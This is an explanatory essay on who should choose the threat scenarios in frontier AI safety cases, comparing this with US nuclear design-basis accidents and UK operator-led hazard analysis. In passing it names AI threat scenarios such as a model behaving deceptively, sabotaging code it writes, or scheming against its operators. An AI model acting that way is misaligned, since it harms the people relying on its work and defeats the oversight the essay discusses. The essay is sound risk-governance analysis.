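# Should a regulator approve in advance the threat scenarios that a frontier AI safety case must address?

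## Safety cases and the choice of scenarios

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated context of use. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms and military equipment, and in several of these industries a regulator must accept the case before it grants a licence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Since 2024, support has grown for using safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made safety cases part of their safety policies, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a research programme on them.

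The writer of a safety case has to decide which dangers to cover. A developer might show convincingly that a model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon, but never consider whether it might sabotage the software it writes. A threat scenario is a described course of events leading to serious harm, whether it begins with a person, a fault or the AI model itself. AI researchers mostly call this a "threat model" or "risk model", and safety engineers call it a "hazardous event". A safety case's scenario list is the set of threat scenarios it undertakes to address.

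Nobody has settled who should draw up the list of threat scenarios for a frontier AI safety case. Feakins and colleagues say the question is relevant to any proposal that a regulator evaluate safety cases, and add that it remains unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify.

### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketches each part for an imaginary model. Much of the later work on AI safety cases builds on this paper.

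The scope defines the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The imaginary model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and anyone with a free online account can use it through the developer's servers. A second AI system watches for misuse and alerts staff. Under the scope's expiry condition, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and added tools, and must prepare a new case once the model improves by more than that.

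A safety case's objectives define what counts as "safe enough". Where safety cases form part of regulation, the regulator typically sets the objective. In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the annual probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more reaches one in ten million (10⁻⁷). Such figures are contested. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) settled for the qualitative objective of "no unacceptable" risk because they judged that nobody could yet measure frontier AI reliably against a numerical threshold.

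In a safety case, arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Buhl and colleagues use an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe even if someone tries to make it cause one. They name several capabilities as red lines and claim that the model crosses none of them. They expected this kind of argument to stop working as models improved, after which a developer would have to argue that safeguards hold or that the model will not misuse its capabilities.

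Evidence consists of the observable facts behind the claims. The sketch lists test results, reports by outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave, a record of the experts who chose the red lines, and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release. It also lists a risk identification report that describes the method and any outside check. The developer must therefore support the scenario list with evidence, as with any other claim. The developer bears the burden of proof throughout, because the system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing.

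AISI uses a similar definition, taken from a British defence standard, but applies it to a system "within a particular training or deployment context". Because that context can be training, the definition affects when any approval should take place.

### How the list enters the argument

In the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, threat scenarios sit below a top-level claim that the AI system poses no unacceptable risk. They split this claim by domain: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the system; and any others the developer identifies. Each domain needs its own safety case. They work out the one for cyberattacks, where a threat scenario specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a person without technical training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively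 as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer turns that scenario into hacking exercises, runs the model on them, and reports the scores.

Good scores on every branch support the claim at the top only if the branches cover all the major risks. Goemans and colleagues therefore add a claim that the developer has identified all major domains of risk, and that the risks, each acceptable alone, remain acceptable when added together. The first part is the completeness claim, which is that the scenario list leaves out nothing that matters. No test of the model can establish it. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on assessments by third parties, including government bodies, or on established methods of hazard analysis.

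The same dependence exists outside AI. *Resolute* (2014), which describes a language for writing such arguments about computer systems, illustrates an argument by enumeration, which names the hazards, shows that the design deals with each, and concludes that the system is acceptably secure. The list of identified hazards is "context", a background condition for the argument, so a reader can check every branch without checking the list. The worked example by Feakins and colleagues has the same structure. They place two hazardous events, deceptive behaviour by the model and help with mass-casualty weapons, under the goal that a frontier system causes no catastrophe. They offer the example only as an illustration, but success on both branches would not establish the goal without some reason to think that nothing else could cause a catastrophe.

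How strongly a developer can claim completeness depends on how it searched for hazards and on the kind of system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) judges that pathways to harm are easier to enumerate for a coding agent that schemes against its operators than for a future superintelligence. A completeness claim that is defensible for a narrow product may therefore not be for a general one.

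Approving a list of scenarios also means approving its level of detail, and the more specific the entries are, the harder it is to defend the claim that the list is complete. Buhl and colleagues think it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually for a general-purpose system in open-ended use, so any workable list consists of categories. The single entry "misuse or malfunction" would make a list complete but useless, while a list of four hundred detailed attacks would give testers plenty to work on but would certainly omit some attacks.

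### The sum over listed and unlisted scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Critics of an influential American study of reactor accidents had objected that an analyst can list only a finite number of the infinitely many possible scenarios, and that the danger lies in those the analyst has not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this point about the method and add a category, "other", for every scenario not named elsewhere in the list.

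With that category in place, the yearly chance of catastrophe has a simple upper limit. Write S₁ to Sₙ for the listed scenarios and U for the occurrence of any unlisted scenario, that is, any course of events that leads to harm and is not on the list. Then:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(S₁) + P(S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) + P(U)

The yearly probability that at least one scenario occurs equals the sum of the scenarios' individual probabilities if no two can happen in the same year; otherwise the sum slightly overstates it. Suppose a developer lists ten scenarios and shows that each has a yearly probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), for a total of 10⁻⁵. Suppose also that the unlisted scenarios total one in a thousand (10⁻³). With these invented figures, the unlisted scenarios contribute 100 times as much risk as the listed ones, so finding and addressing them could reduce the total far more than further work on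 the listed ones.

| | Listed scenarios | Unlisted scenarios | Upper limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.00101 |
| After a tenfold cut in every listed risk | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001001 |
| After a tenfold cut in the unlisted risk instead | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |

Making all ten listed scenarios ten times safer lowers the total risk by less than one per cent, whereas the same improvement in the unlisted scenarios lowers it by almost 90 per cent. If the unlisted scenarios kill on the scale covered by the 10⁻⁷ objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, they alone would exceed that limit by a factor of ten thousand, whatever the developer proved about the listed ones.

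Is one in a thousand a reasonable guess for the remainder? Nobody knows, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why it is unlikely to be tiny. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the probability on condition that its argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

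Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also argue that almost any correction to a figure already close to zero raises it, in reply to the objection that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the estimate.

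A safety case can be flawed because its list of scenarios is incomplete. If a reviewer estimates a one in ten chance that the list omits a serious scenario, and a one in a hundred chance that the omitted scenario would occur in a given year, the annual risk is already 10⁻³ before counting any listed scenarios. Few people who have seen AI systems surprise their developers would consider those estimates too high.

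Kaplan and Garrick thought that analysts could estimate the "other" category like any other quantity, by using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence here is that no such scenario has yet occurred. If unlisted accidents happen at a constant rate r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to about 5% when rT reaches 3. Ruling out a rate above 10⁻³ per year with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 years of operation without such an accident, and ruling out a rate above 10⁻⁷ takes about 30 million. An industry with hundreds of similar plants can make progress toward the 3,000 years by combining their operating records, but a frontier model stays in service for a few years at most, and its successor differs from it in important ways.

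Another weakness of their proposal is that the "other" category can never contain a past accident because, as they note, analysts would have added any unlisted scenario to the list after it occurred. The category's record therefore can't show which accidents the list missed. A fairer measure would be how many past accidents were already on the list when they happened.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), and they doubt that anyone can reach such levels for claims about uncertain future events. The claim that the list of threat scenarios is complete is another component of this kind. If every component must hold and a reviewer is only 80%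 sure that the list is complete, confidence in the whole case cannot exceed 80%, however good the tests. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a credible search for gaps needs challengers from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

Nuclear regulators use the term "completeness uncertainty" for the possibility that a risk analysis leaves something out. NUREG-1855, guidance on uncertainty from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), treats it as one of three kinds of uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. The guidance concerns probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often accident sequences occur and how much harm each does. For items missing from the calculation, it recommends a bounding analysis, an estimate deliberately set on the high side. This works for gaps the analyst can name, such as a type of hazard that the plant's model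 does not cover, but it gives no estimate of the risk from hazards nobody has thought of.

Some safeguards can reduce the risk from unlisted scenarios without anyone lengthening the list. Goemans and colleagues test the least demanding attacks first, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones, listed or not. They think a developer may be unable to foresee new kinds of cyberattack, so for those they rely instead on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and a response plan. However, inability protects against unforeseen attacks only while models remain weak, and a response plan depends on the developer being able to withdraw the model, which it can't do after publishing the model's weights for anyone to copy.

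### Four arrangements for choosing the list

A regulator can write the list of threat scenarios itself. Every developer must then address the same prescribed scenarios. Because the regulator chose them, it, rather than the developer, is responsible for the claim that the list is complete.

Alternatively, the developer proposes a list of scenarios, and the regulator decides whether to accept it before the developer trains or deploys the model. This acceptance, called pre-approval, is binding and separate from acceptance of the finished safety case. The developer still selects the scenarios through its own analysis, but the regulator has agreed that they suffice.

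Buhl and colleagues report that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, the operator chooses how to assess its risks and the regulator judges the finished case before granting a licence. The regulator can reject a case because a scenario is missing, but by then the operator has built its argument around the scenarios it chose. Nuclear regulators reduce this problem by commenting on early drafts, so the operator hears objections sooner, though the comments don't bind either side.

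The remaining option is for the developer to choose the scenarios without anyone's approval. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a government could still require developers to submit safety cases, without having the power to block a release, or use a case afterwards to judge whether a developer was negligent. Neither measure lets outsiders influence the list of scenarios before the developer decides whether to release.

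Real regimes mix these arrangements. A law can prescribe three scenarios and leave the developer to find the rest, but someone must still be responsible for the claim that the developer has found them all.

### What a regulator approves, and when

When a regulator accepts a list of threat scenarios, it decides which threats the developer must address. It judges whether the developer has addressed them well enough when it reviews the safety case, so it can accept a list in March and refuse the case in October because the test results are poor. But a regulator that accepts a finished case as proof of safety also accepts the claim that the list is complete, even if nobody examined the list.

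When the regulator approves the scenarios matters as much as what it approves. Before training there is no model to test, so a developer cannot complete an inability argument from test scores. It can draw up a scenario list, but only from a forecast of the model's capabilities. Before deployment the list can reflect test scores, but by then the model has existed for some time and may already be in use inside the company. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for deployment decisions, and Buhl and colleagues take deployment as their main example, but both accept that a safety case could also inform the decision to train.

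Feakins and colleagues object to this emphasis on deployment. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing before release is one of many steps. They think a developer should identify hazards before building a system and keep the safety argument up to date until it retires the system. A regulator that took this view would want to see the scenario list early.

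The regulator would also have to review the list of scenarios again whenever it changed. Buhl and colleagues want developers to name in advance the events that force a revision, such as a new technique for getting around a model's safeguards or a marked gain in capability after release. A one-time approval does not settle whether, after such an event, the developer may keep operating the model under the old list while the regulator considers the new one.

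## US reactors: accidents listed by the regulator

In licensing American power reactors, the regulator comes close to writing the scenario list itself. Since the early 1970s, the NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, have told companies which accidents a reactor must withstand, how to calculate the course of each one, and what result counts as a pass. These are called design basis accidents. Each company does the calculations for its own plant, and the NRC reviews them before it grants a licence.

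### Where the list comes from

The broadest requirements are the General Design Criteria, 55 rules in an appendix to the main licensing regulation, 10 CFR Part 50. Most describe what the plant must be able to do. Criterion 35, for example, requires abundant emergency cooling for the reactor core even if one component fails and either the grid or the plant's own generators are unavailable. A few criteria name specific accidents. Criterion 28 requires the designer to consider what happens if a control rod, which damps the chain reaction, shoots out of the core.

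The detailed list is in chapter 15 of the Standard Review Plan (NUREG-0800), the manual that NRC staff use to review applications for reactors cooled by ordinary water. It groups events by their first effect on the plant, such as too little heat removal by the coolant, a rise in power, or a loss of coolant. It also sorts them by likelihood. An anticipated operational occurrence is an event that operators should expect at least once in a plant's life, such as losing power from the grid, and it must not damage the fuel. A postulated accident is one that nobody expects at a given plant, such as the rupture of a main coolant pipe. Some fuel may then fail, but water must still be able to cool the core, and the radiation dose off the site must stay within limits.

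The manual is not law, and an applicant may depart from it by explaining how its own approach satisfies the regulations. The regulations give little help with choosing events. They use "design basis events" to decide which equipment must meet the strictest quality standards, but the NRC acknowledges in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule it proposed in July 2026, that Part 50 has no general definition of the term and no criteria for selecting the events. Reviewers have traditionally taken them from chapter 15. The list therefore rests largely on engineering judgement recorded in staff guidance, although it determines much of what a company has to build.

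### A large pipe break, step by step

In a large loss-of-coolant accident, a main pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps releasing heat, at first about 7% of full power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts, with little water left to carry it away. The rule for this accident, 10 CFR 50.46, dates from 1974. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* gives its wording as of July 2026.

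The NRC prescribes the type of accident, a pipe break in the cooling system, and the applicant looks for its most damaging version. The largest break to consider is a "double-ended rupture" of the largest pipe, in which the pipe separates completely and water pours out of both ends. The applicant must also calculate smaller breaks in different places, and run enough cases to be sure of having found the worst.

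Next, the analyst assumes the single additional failure that most weakens the emergency cooling, often a diesel generator that does not start. If the grid is also down, the pumps that depend on that generator do not run, and the remaining set must cool the core alone. The analyst does not have to assume that the other generator fails as well.

Applicants can do the calculation in two ways. The older method, in Appendix K to Part 50, pessimistically assumes that the reactor has been running at 102% of its licensed power and that the leftover heat is 20% above a standard estimate. Since 1988, applicants have been allowed to use a realistic model instead, if they estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits.

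The result must satisfy five limits. The cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, must not get hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C), and oxidation must not consume more than 17% of its thickness at any point. Hot cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat and leaves the metal brittle enough to shatter when cold water returns. The reaction also produces hydrogen, which can explode, so the total must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as the remaining radioactivity requires. A 2007 analysis of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona gave a peak cladding temperature of 2,110°F for the worst break, 90°F below the limit.

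The rule also covers later corrections. If a company changes its model or finds an error, and the calculated peak temperature moves by more than 50°F, the company must tell the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Smaller changes go into a yearly report. These duties concern the calculation, so a company can fulfil them without asking whether its plant faces an accident that is not on the list.

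Fixing the scenario, the method and the limits makes plants easy to compare and leaves an applicant little room to argue, but the numbers are slow to change. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits because research had found further ways in which cladding becomes brittle, but the 17% oxidation limit was still in force twelve years later. A petition described in the Federal Register (2025) asked the NRC to drop the temperature and oxidation limits and instead cap ruptures at 1% of fuel rods in a small break and 10% in a large one.

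### Small breaks, operators and Three Mile Island

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, whose critics Kaplan and Garrick later answered. The study started with many initiating events, the first failures or disturbances in an accident, and estimated how often each would lead to a melted core through any combination of later failures, not just a single one. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Large pipe breaks contributed little to this figure. Small breaks and routine disturbances contributed much more, because they happen far more often and equipment faults or human error can make them worse.

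The study had gaps too. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers, reviewed this history for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They say the study used uncertain data on equipment reliability and overlooked some causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment. In January 1979 the Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

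On 28 March 1979 an accident of the kind the study had highlighted wrecked a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down as it should. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so the plant lost coolant as it would through a small break. The emergency pumps started automatically. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument showed a high water level in the tank that regulates pressure. The operators had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water. Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

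The regulator's list already included small breaks, since 10 CFR 50.46 covers breaks of every size up to that of the largest pipe. But the required analyses did not consider that operators might misread the accident and turn down a safety system that was working. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, criticised the attention given to large breaks. These develop so fast that equipment must respond automatically, whereas smaller accidents develop slowly and their outcome can depend on what people do.

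The industry had also had a warning in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut back the emergency water. That reactor was at low power, and the operators found the leak in about twenty minutes. No clear account of this reached the operators at Three Mile Island. An approved entry such as "small loss of coolant" can therefore rest on an untested assumption about how people will behave, and a regulator who checks only that the entry is present will not notice it.

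After the accident, the NRC required new analyses of small breaks, better instruments and more training. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators respond to symptoms, such as a core that is losing its cooling, without first identifying the accident. These procedures give some protection against accidents that nobody has listed.

### Failure to shut down and station blackout

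The NRC has since added new types of accident to its requirements. Reactor engineers had worried since 1969 that the control rods might fail to enter the core during a disturbance, allowing the chain reaction to continue. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system failed twice within four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. The following year the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.62, which requires backup equipment, separate from the ordinary shutdown system, to limit the damage from such a failure.

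A station blackout is the loss of both the grid and the plant's own emergency generators. The single-failure assumption kept it out of the design basis, because several generators must fail together. The Reactor Safety Study identified it as a potentially important source of risk in 1975, but the NRC did not adopt a rule until 1988. That rule, 10 CFR 50.63, requires each plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover. The NRC extended its requirements again after the 2011 accident at Fukushima.

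Neither event became a design basis accident. The NRC says experience has shown that it can deal with them adequately under less demanding rules, and it now calls them "beyond design basis events". Companies can use realistic assumptions to analyse them and can rely on equipment below the highest quality grade. A regulator can therefore add a scenario to its list without demanding the same proof as for the other entries, which makes additions less burdensome.

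Even so, the additions came thirteen and fifteen years after someone identified the problem. Reactors run for decades, so a late rule still protected most of the plants that needed it. Several generations of frontier AI models would have gone out of service in that time.

### Events drawn from a risk assessment

Chapter 15 suits reactors cooled by ordinary water. A reactor cooled by helium or molten salt may have no large pipe of pressurised water that could break, and it may have dangers that Chapter 15 omits. The nuclear industry developed another method in its Licensing Modernization Project and set it out in the guide NEI 18-04. In June 2020 the NRC endorsed this method in Regulatory Guide 1.233 for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Applicants can choose whether to use it.

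The applicant first searches its own design for initiating events. It then uses a probabilistic risk assessment to follow each one through the successes and failures of the plant's safety systems, and estimates how often each resulting sequence would occur. Similar sequences go together into families, which the applicant sorts by frequency per plant-year:

- Anticipated operational occurrences happen more often than once in a hundred years (10⁻²).
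- Design basis events fall between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴.
- Beyond design basis events fall between 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, or once in two million years.

Suppose the main coolant pump in a hypothetical reactor stops once every twenty years, or 0.05 times a year. The backup cooling fails to start in 2% of cases. Air flowing past the reactor vessel should then remove the heat, but this fails in 0.5% of those cases.

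| Invented sequence | Calculation | Frequency per plant-year | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump stops, backup cooling works | 0.05 × 0.98 | 0.049 | Anticipated operational occurrence |
| Pump stops, backup fails, air cooling works | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.995 | about 0.001 | Design basis event |
| Pump stops, backup and air cooling both fail | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.005 | 0.000005 | Beyond design basis event |

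The applicant compares the frequency and radiation dose of each sequence with a target that allows larger doses only at lower frequencies. From each design basis event it derives a design basis accident, in which only equipment of the highest quality grade works, and analyses that accident conservatively. It must separately show that the plant has defence in depth, meaning that safety does not depend on any single barrier or system. The NRC reviews the risk assessment, the choice of events and the resulting design.

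This method produces a list specific to the plant, but small changes in an estimate can remove a scenario. If the applicant decided that air cooling fails in only 0.02% of cases, the third sequence would occur 2 × 10⁻⁷ times a year and drop below the lowest band. The applicant would keep it in the risk assessment to check for sudden jumps in harm, but would no longer have to treat it as a licensing event. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the applicant has allowed for common causes of failure. A fire that disabled the backup cooling and blocked the air ducts could make the third sequence far more frequent than the estimate in the table.

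The applicant, rather than the regulator, now claims that the list is complete. TerraPower used this method to choose the design basis events for the sodium-cooled reactor it is building at Kemmerer, Wyoming, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The NRC gave the project the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades.

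### What pre-application review settles

A developer can start discussing its events with the NRC years before it applies for a licence. It can send the staff white papers for informal, non-binding comment. It can also submit a topical report for formal review, for example on its method of selecting events. If the staff approve the report, applicants can cite it, and the staff will not normally reopen the question unless new information appears or the application goes beyond the conditions of the approval. The commissioners and the boards that hear legal challenges to licences can still disagree with the staff.

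Ordinary pre-application reviews generally settle how the developer will find and sort its events. They can't settle the final list, because the risk assessment changes as engineers complete the design, so they are weaker than pre-approval.

The NRC makes firmer commitments at later stages. A construction permit lets a company build, but it approves the safety of a design feature only if the company requests that approval and the permit includes it. A standard design approval commits the NRC's staff, but not its commissioners, to rely on the staff's earlier review unless significant new information emerges. A design certification is a regulation that binds the whole agency, and the NRC can change it only on limited grounds.

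Under its July 2026 proposal, the NRC would give similar protection to the reusable parts of designs it approves through ordinary licences. Later applicants could cite such a design without showing again that it is adequate. If a safety concern emerged, the NRC could still act under its backfitting rule, which generally requires it to show that a change would substantially improve safety and justify its cost. The cost test does not apply to measures needed for adequate protection of the public.

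Binding approval therefore shifts the burden of proof to the NRC. The applicant must first show that it has chosen the right accidents to analyze, but once the NRC has approved them, it usually has to show that adding another is worth the expense.

### Part 53 and the reform ordered in May 2025

In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor. These rules, 10 CFR Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 is optional, and applicants can still use the older routes in Parts 50 and 52, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). It makes probabilistic risk assessment central and draws on the project behind NEI 18-04, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced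 Reactors*. NRC officials expect it to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

A wider revision is under way. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. Among other things, it told the agency to adopt numerical thresholds that would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC published its proposal for reactor licensing on 16 July 2026, and draft guidance issued with it contains the thresholds. These differ from the bands in NEI 18-04:

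| | NEI 18-04 | NRC draft guidance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant sorts | Whole accident sequences | Initiating events |
| Anticipated occurrences | Above 10⁻² per plant-year | Included in design basis events |
| Design basis events | 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year or more |
| Beyond design basis events | 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, plus events that regulations name |
| Rarer events | Outside the bands | No evaluation unless another regulation requires it |

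Under the draft guidance, all three invented sequences would belong to one design basis event, the stopped pump, which the applicant would analyse by the traditional methods. These methods assume a single further failure, so the analysis could omit the sequence in which both cooling systems fail.

The NRC would also let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria by giving reasons in the application instead of requesting a formal exemption. Criterion 28 would no longer prescribe the ejection of a control rod as an accident to address, and the applicant could propose a different accident suited to its design. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal also removes detailed references to loss-of-coolant analyses from the rules for the contents of construction permit applications. The NRC acknowledges that some events could be dropped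 as non-credible, but failure to shut down and station blackout would remain because regulations name them.

The main argument for the change is that the old list fits older technology, so designers of newer reactors waste effort analysing accidents that cannot happen instead of those that can. In the announcement by the NRC (2026), chairman Ho Nieh said that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine reports that he also denied the agency is rushing, saying that much of the technical basis has been in development for more than a decade. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save it and the industry $1.86 billion.

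The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the Commission, supports the proposal "at a high level" but has reservations about the events. The committee's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) warns that the two methods use the same terms in different ways and could confuse applicants. It also questions the draft guidance's statement that a plant complying with Part 50 automatically has adequate defence in depth. The rules on blackout and failure to shut down came from experience with water-cooled reactors, so analysing those events may not be enough for a reactor with an unfamiliar coolant and little operating history. The committee suggests judging events by their consequences as well as their frequency.

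The lack of operating history also makes the thresholds hard to apply. Showing with 95% confidence that an event's frequency is below 10⁻⁴ a year takes about 30,000 reactor-years without the event. All the world's power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000, nearly all with older designs. For a new design, the applicant has to estimate frequencies from component data and models. The draft guidance partly allows for this by using the upper 95% confidence bound on each frequency, so greater uncertainty can move an event into a stricter category.

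Other critics worry more about the regulator than about the thresholds. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the 2025 order reduces the NRC's independence and pressures it to abandon established safety principles without tested replacements. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) accepts the goal of faster licensing but warns against damaging public confidence in independent oversight. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The loss matters more when applicants choose their own events, because a reviewer needs experience to notice what an unfamiliar risk assessment has left out.

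The NRC has finished some parts of the reform. In October 2026 it allowed applicants to reuse evidence from reactors that the Energy and Defense departments had authorised. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other opponents feared that this would bypass civilian oversight, but the NRC replied that it would still review each application independently. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that in November the NRC adopted deadlines for contested licensing hearings, usually within an 18-month schedule for the most complex cases. The rule containing the new event definitions was still to come. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's schedule (2026) listed its publication for 29 December 2026, though Nieh had said the Commission's review might run into early 2027.

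The NRC is also narrowing the advisory committee's role. A rule published on 17 November would limit the committee to reviews the agency considers legally required and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee would lose its power to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the rule as consistent with the committee's mission of advising on new technologies. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

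## UK nuclear sites and oil platforms: hazards listed by the operator

In Britain, the company that runs a nuclear site or an oil platform has to find the hazards itself. British regulators publish no equivalent of the NRC's chapter 15. They examine how the company searched and what it found, and they can withhold permission to operate if the search was poor.

Nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. The operator must also reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means taking every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

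ONR's inspectors judge safety cases against the current edition of its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020), which revised a 2014 text. The principles are guidance, and a company may depart from them if it can show equivalent safety. Between July and September 2026 ONR consulted on a replacement, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date of the final version, so details of the draft could still change.

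### How the operator searches for faults

Under the draft principles, the operator should first identify every initiating fault (ONR's name for an initiating event) that could give anyone a significant dose of radiation or let a significant quantity of radioactive material escape. ONR treats a dose as significant from 0.5 millisieverts on the site and 0.1 off it. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources. The search should cover equipment failures, human errors, and hazards such as fires and floods, in every operating state of the plant. It should also cover combinations, such as an earthquake that starts a fire. The operator has to justify excluding any hazard.

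Operators use several methods to identify hazards, and ONR (2022) has an appendix on them for inspectors. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team works through the plant one section at a time and asks what would happen if the flow there stopped, reversed or ran too fast. The questions prompt people to consider failures they might not have thought of otherwise. The written record lets an inspector see which parts of the plant the team examined.

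ONR defines the task by the harm to be prevented, so the operator must list any fault that could cause that harm, even one ONR has never mentioned. The operator remains responsible for the claim that the list is complete.

### Which faults the plant must withstand

The operator next decides which faults belong in the design basis, the set the plant must withstand under conservative assumptions. The operator may leave out internal faults and man-made hazards with a best-estimate frequency below about 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 100,000 years.

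For natural hazards, the established level is 10⁻⁴ a year, estimated conservatively. For instance, the operator works out the flood height that the sea has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding in any year, and designs the plant to withstand it. Over a 60-year life, the chance of a higher flood is about 0.6%. The draft would let operators choose a frequency between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, with appropriate conservatism. Measurements of floods and earthquakes rarely go back more than a few centuries, so these figures are extrapolated. Partly for this reason, the operator must also check that a slightly worse event would not increase the risk disproportionately.

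A fault can also stay out of the design basis if the radiation dose would be low enough even with no protection working. The acceptable dose depends on how often the fault occurs:

| Frequency of the initiating fault per year | Dose on the site (millisieverts) | Dose off the site (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁻³ | 20 | 1 |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 100 |

Frequency cut-offs can be manipulated. Suppose a length of pipe is expected to burst 4 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, often enough to be in the design basis. An analyst could divide the pipe into eight sections, give each a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and exclude all eight from the design basis. Under the draft principles, operators should not split up events that lead to similar accidents in order to avoid providing protection.

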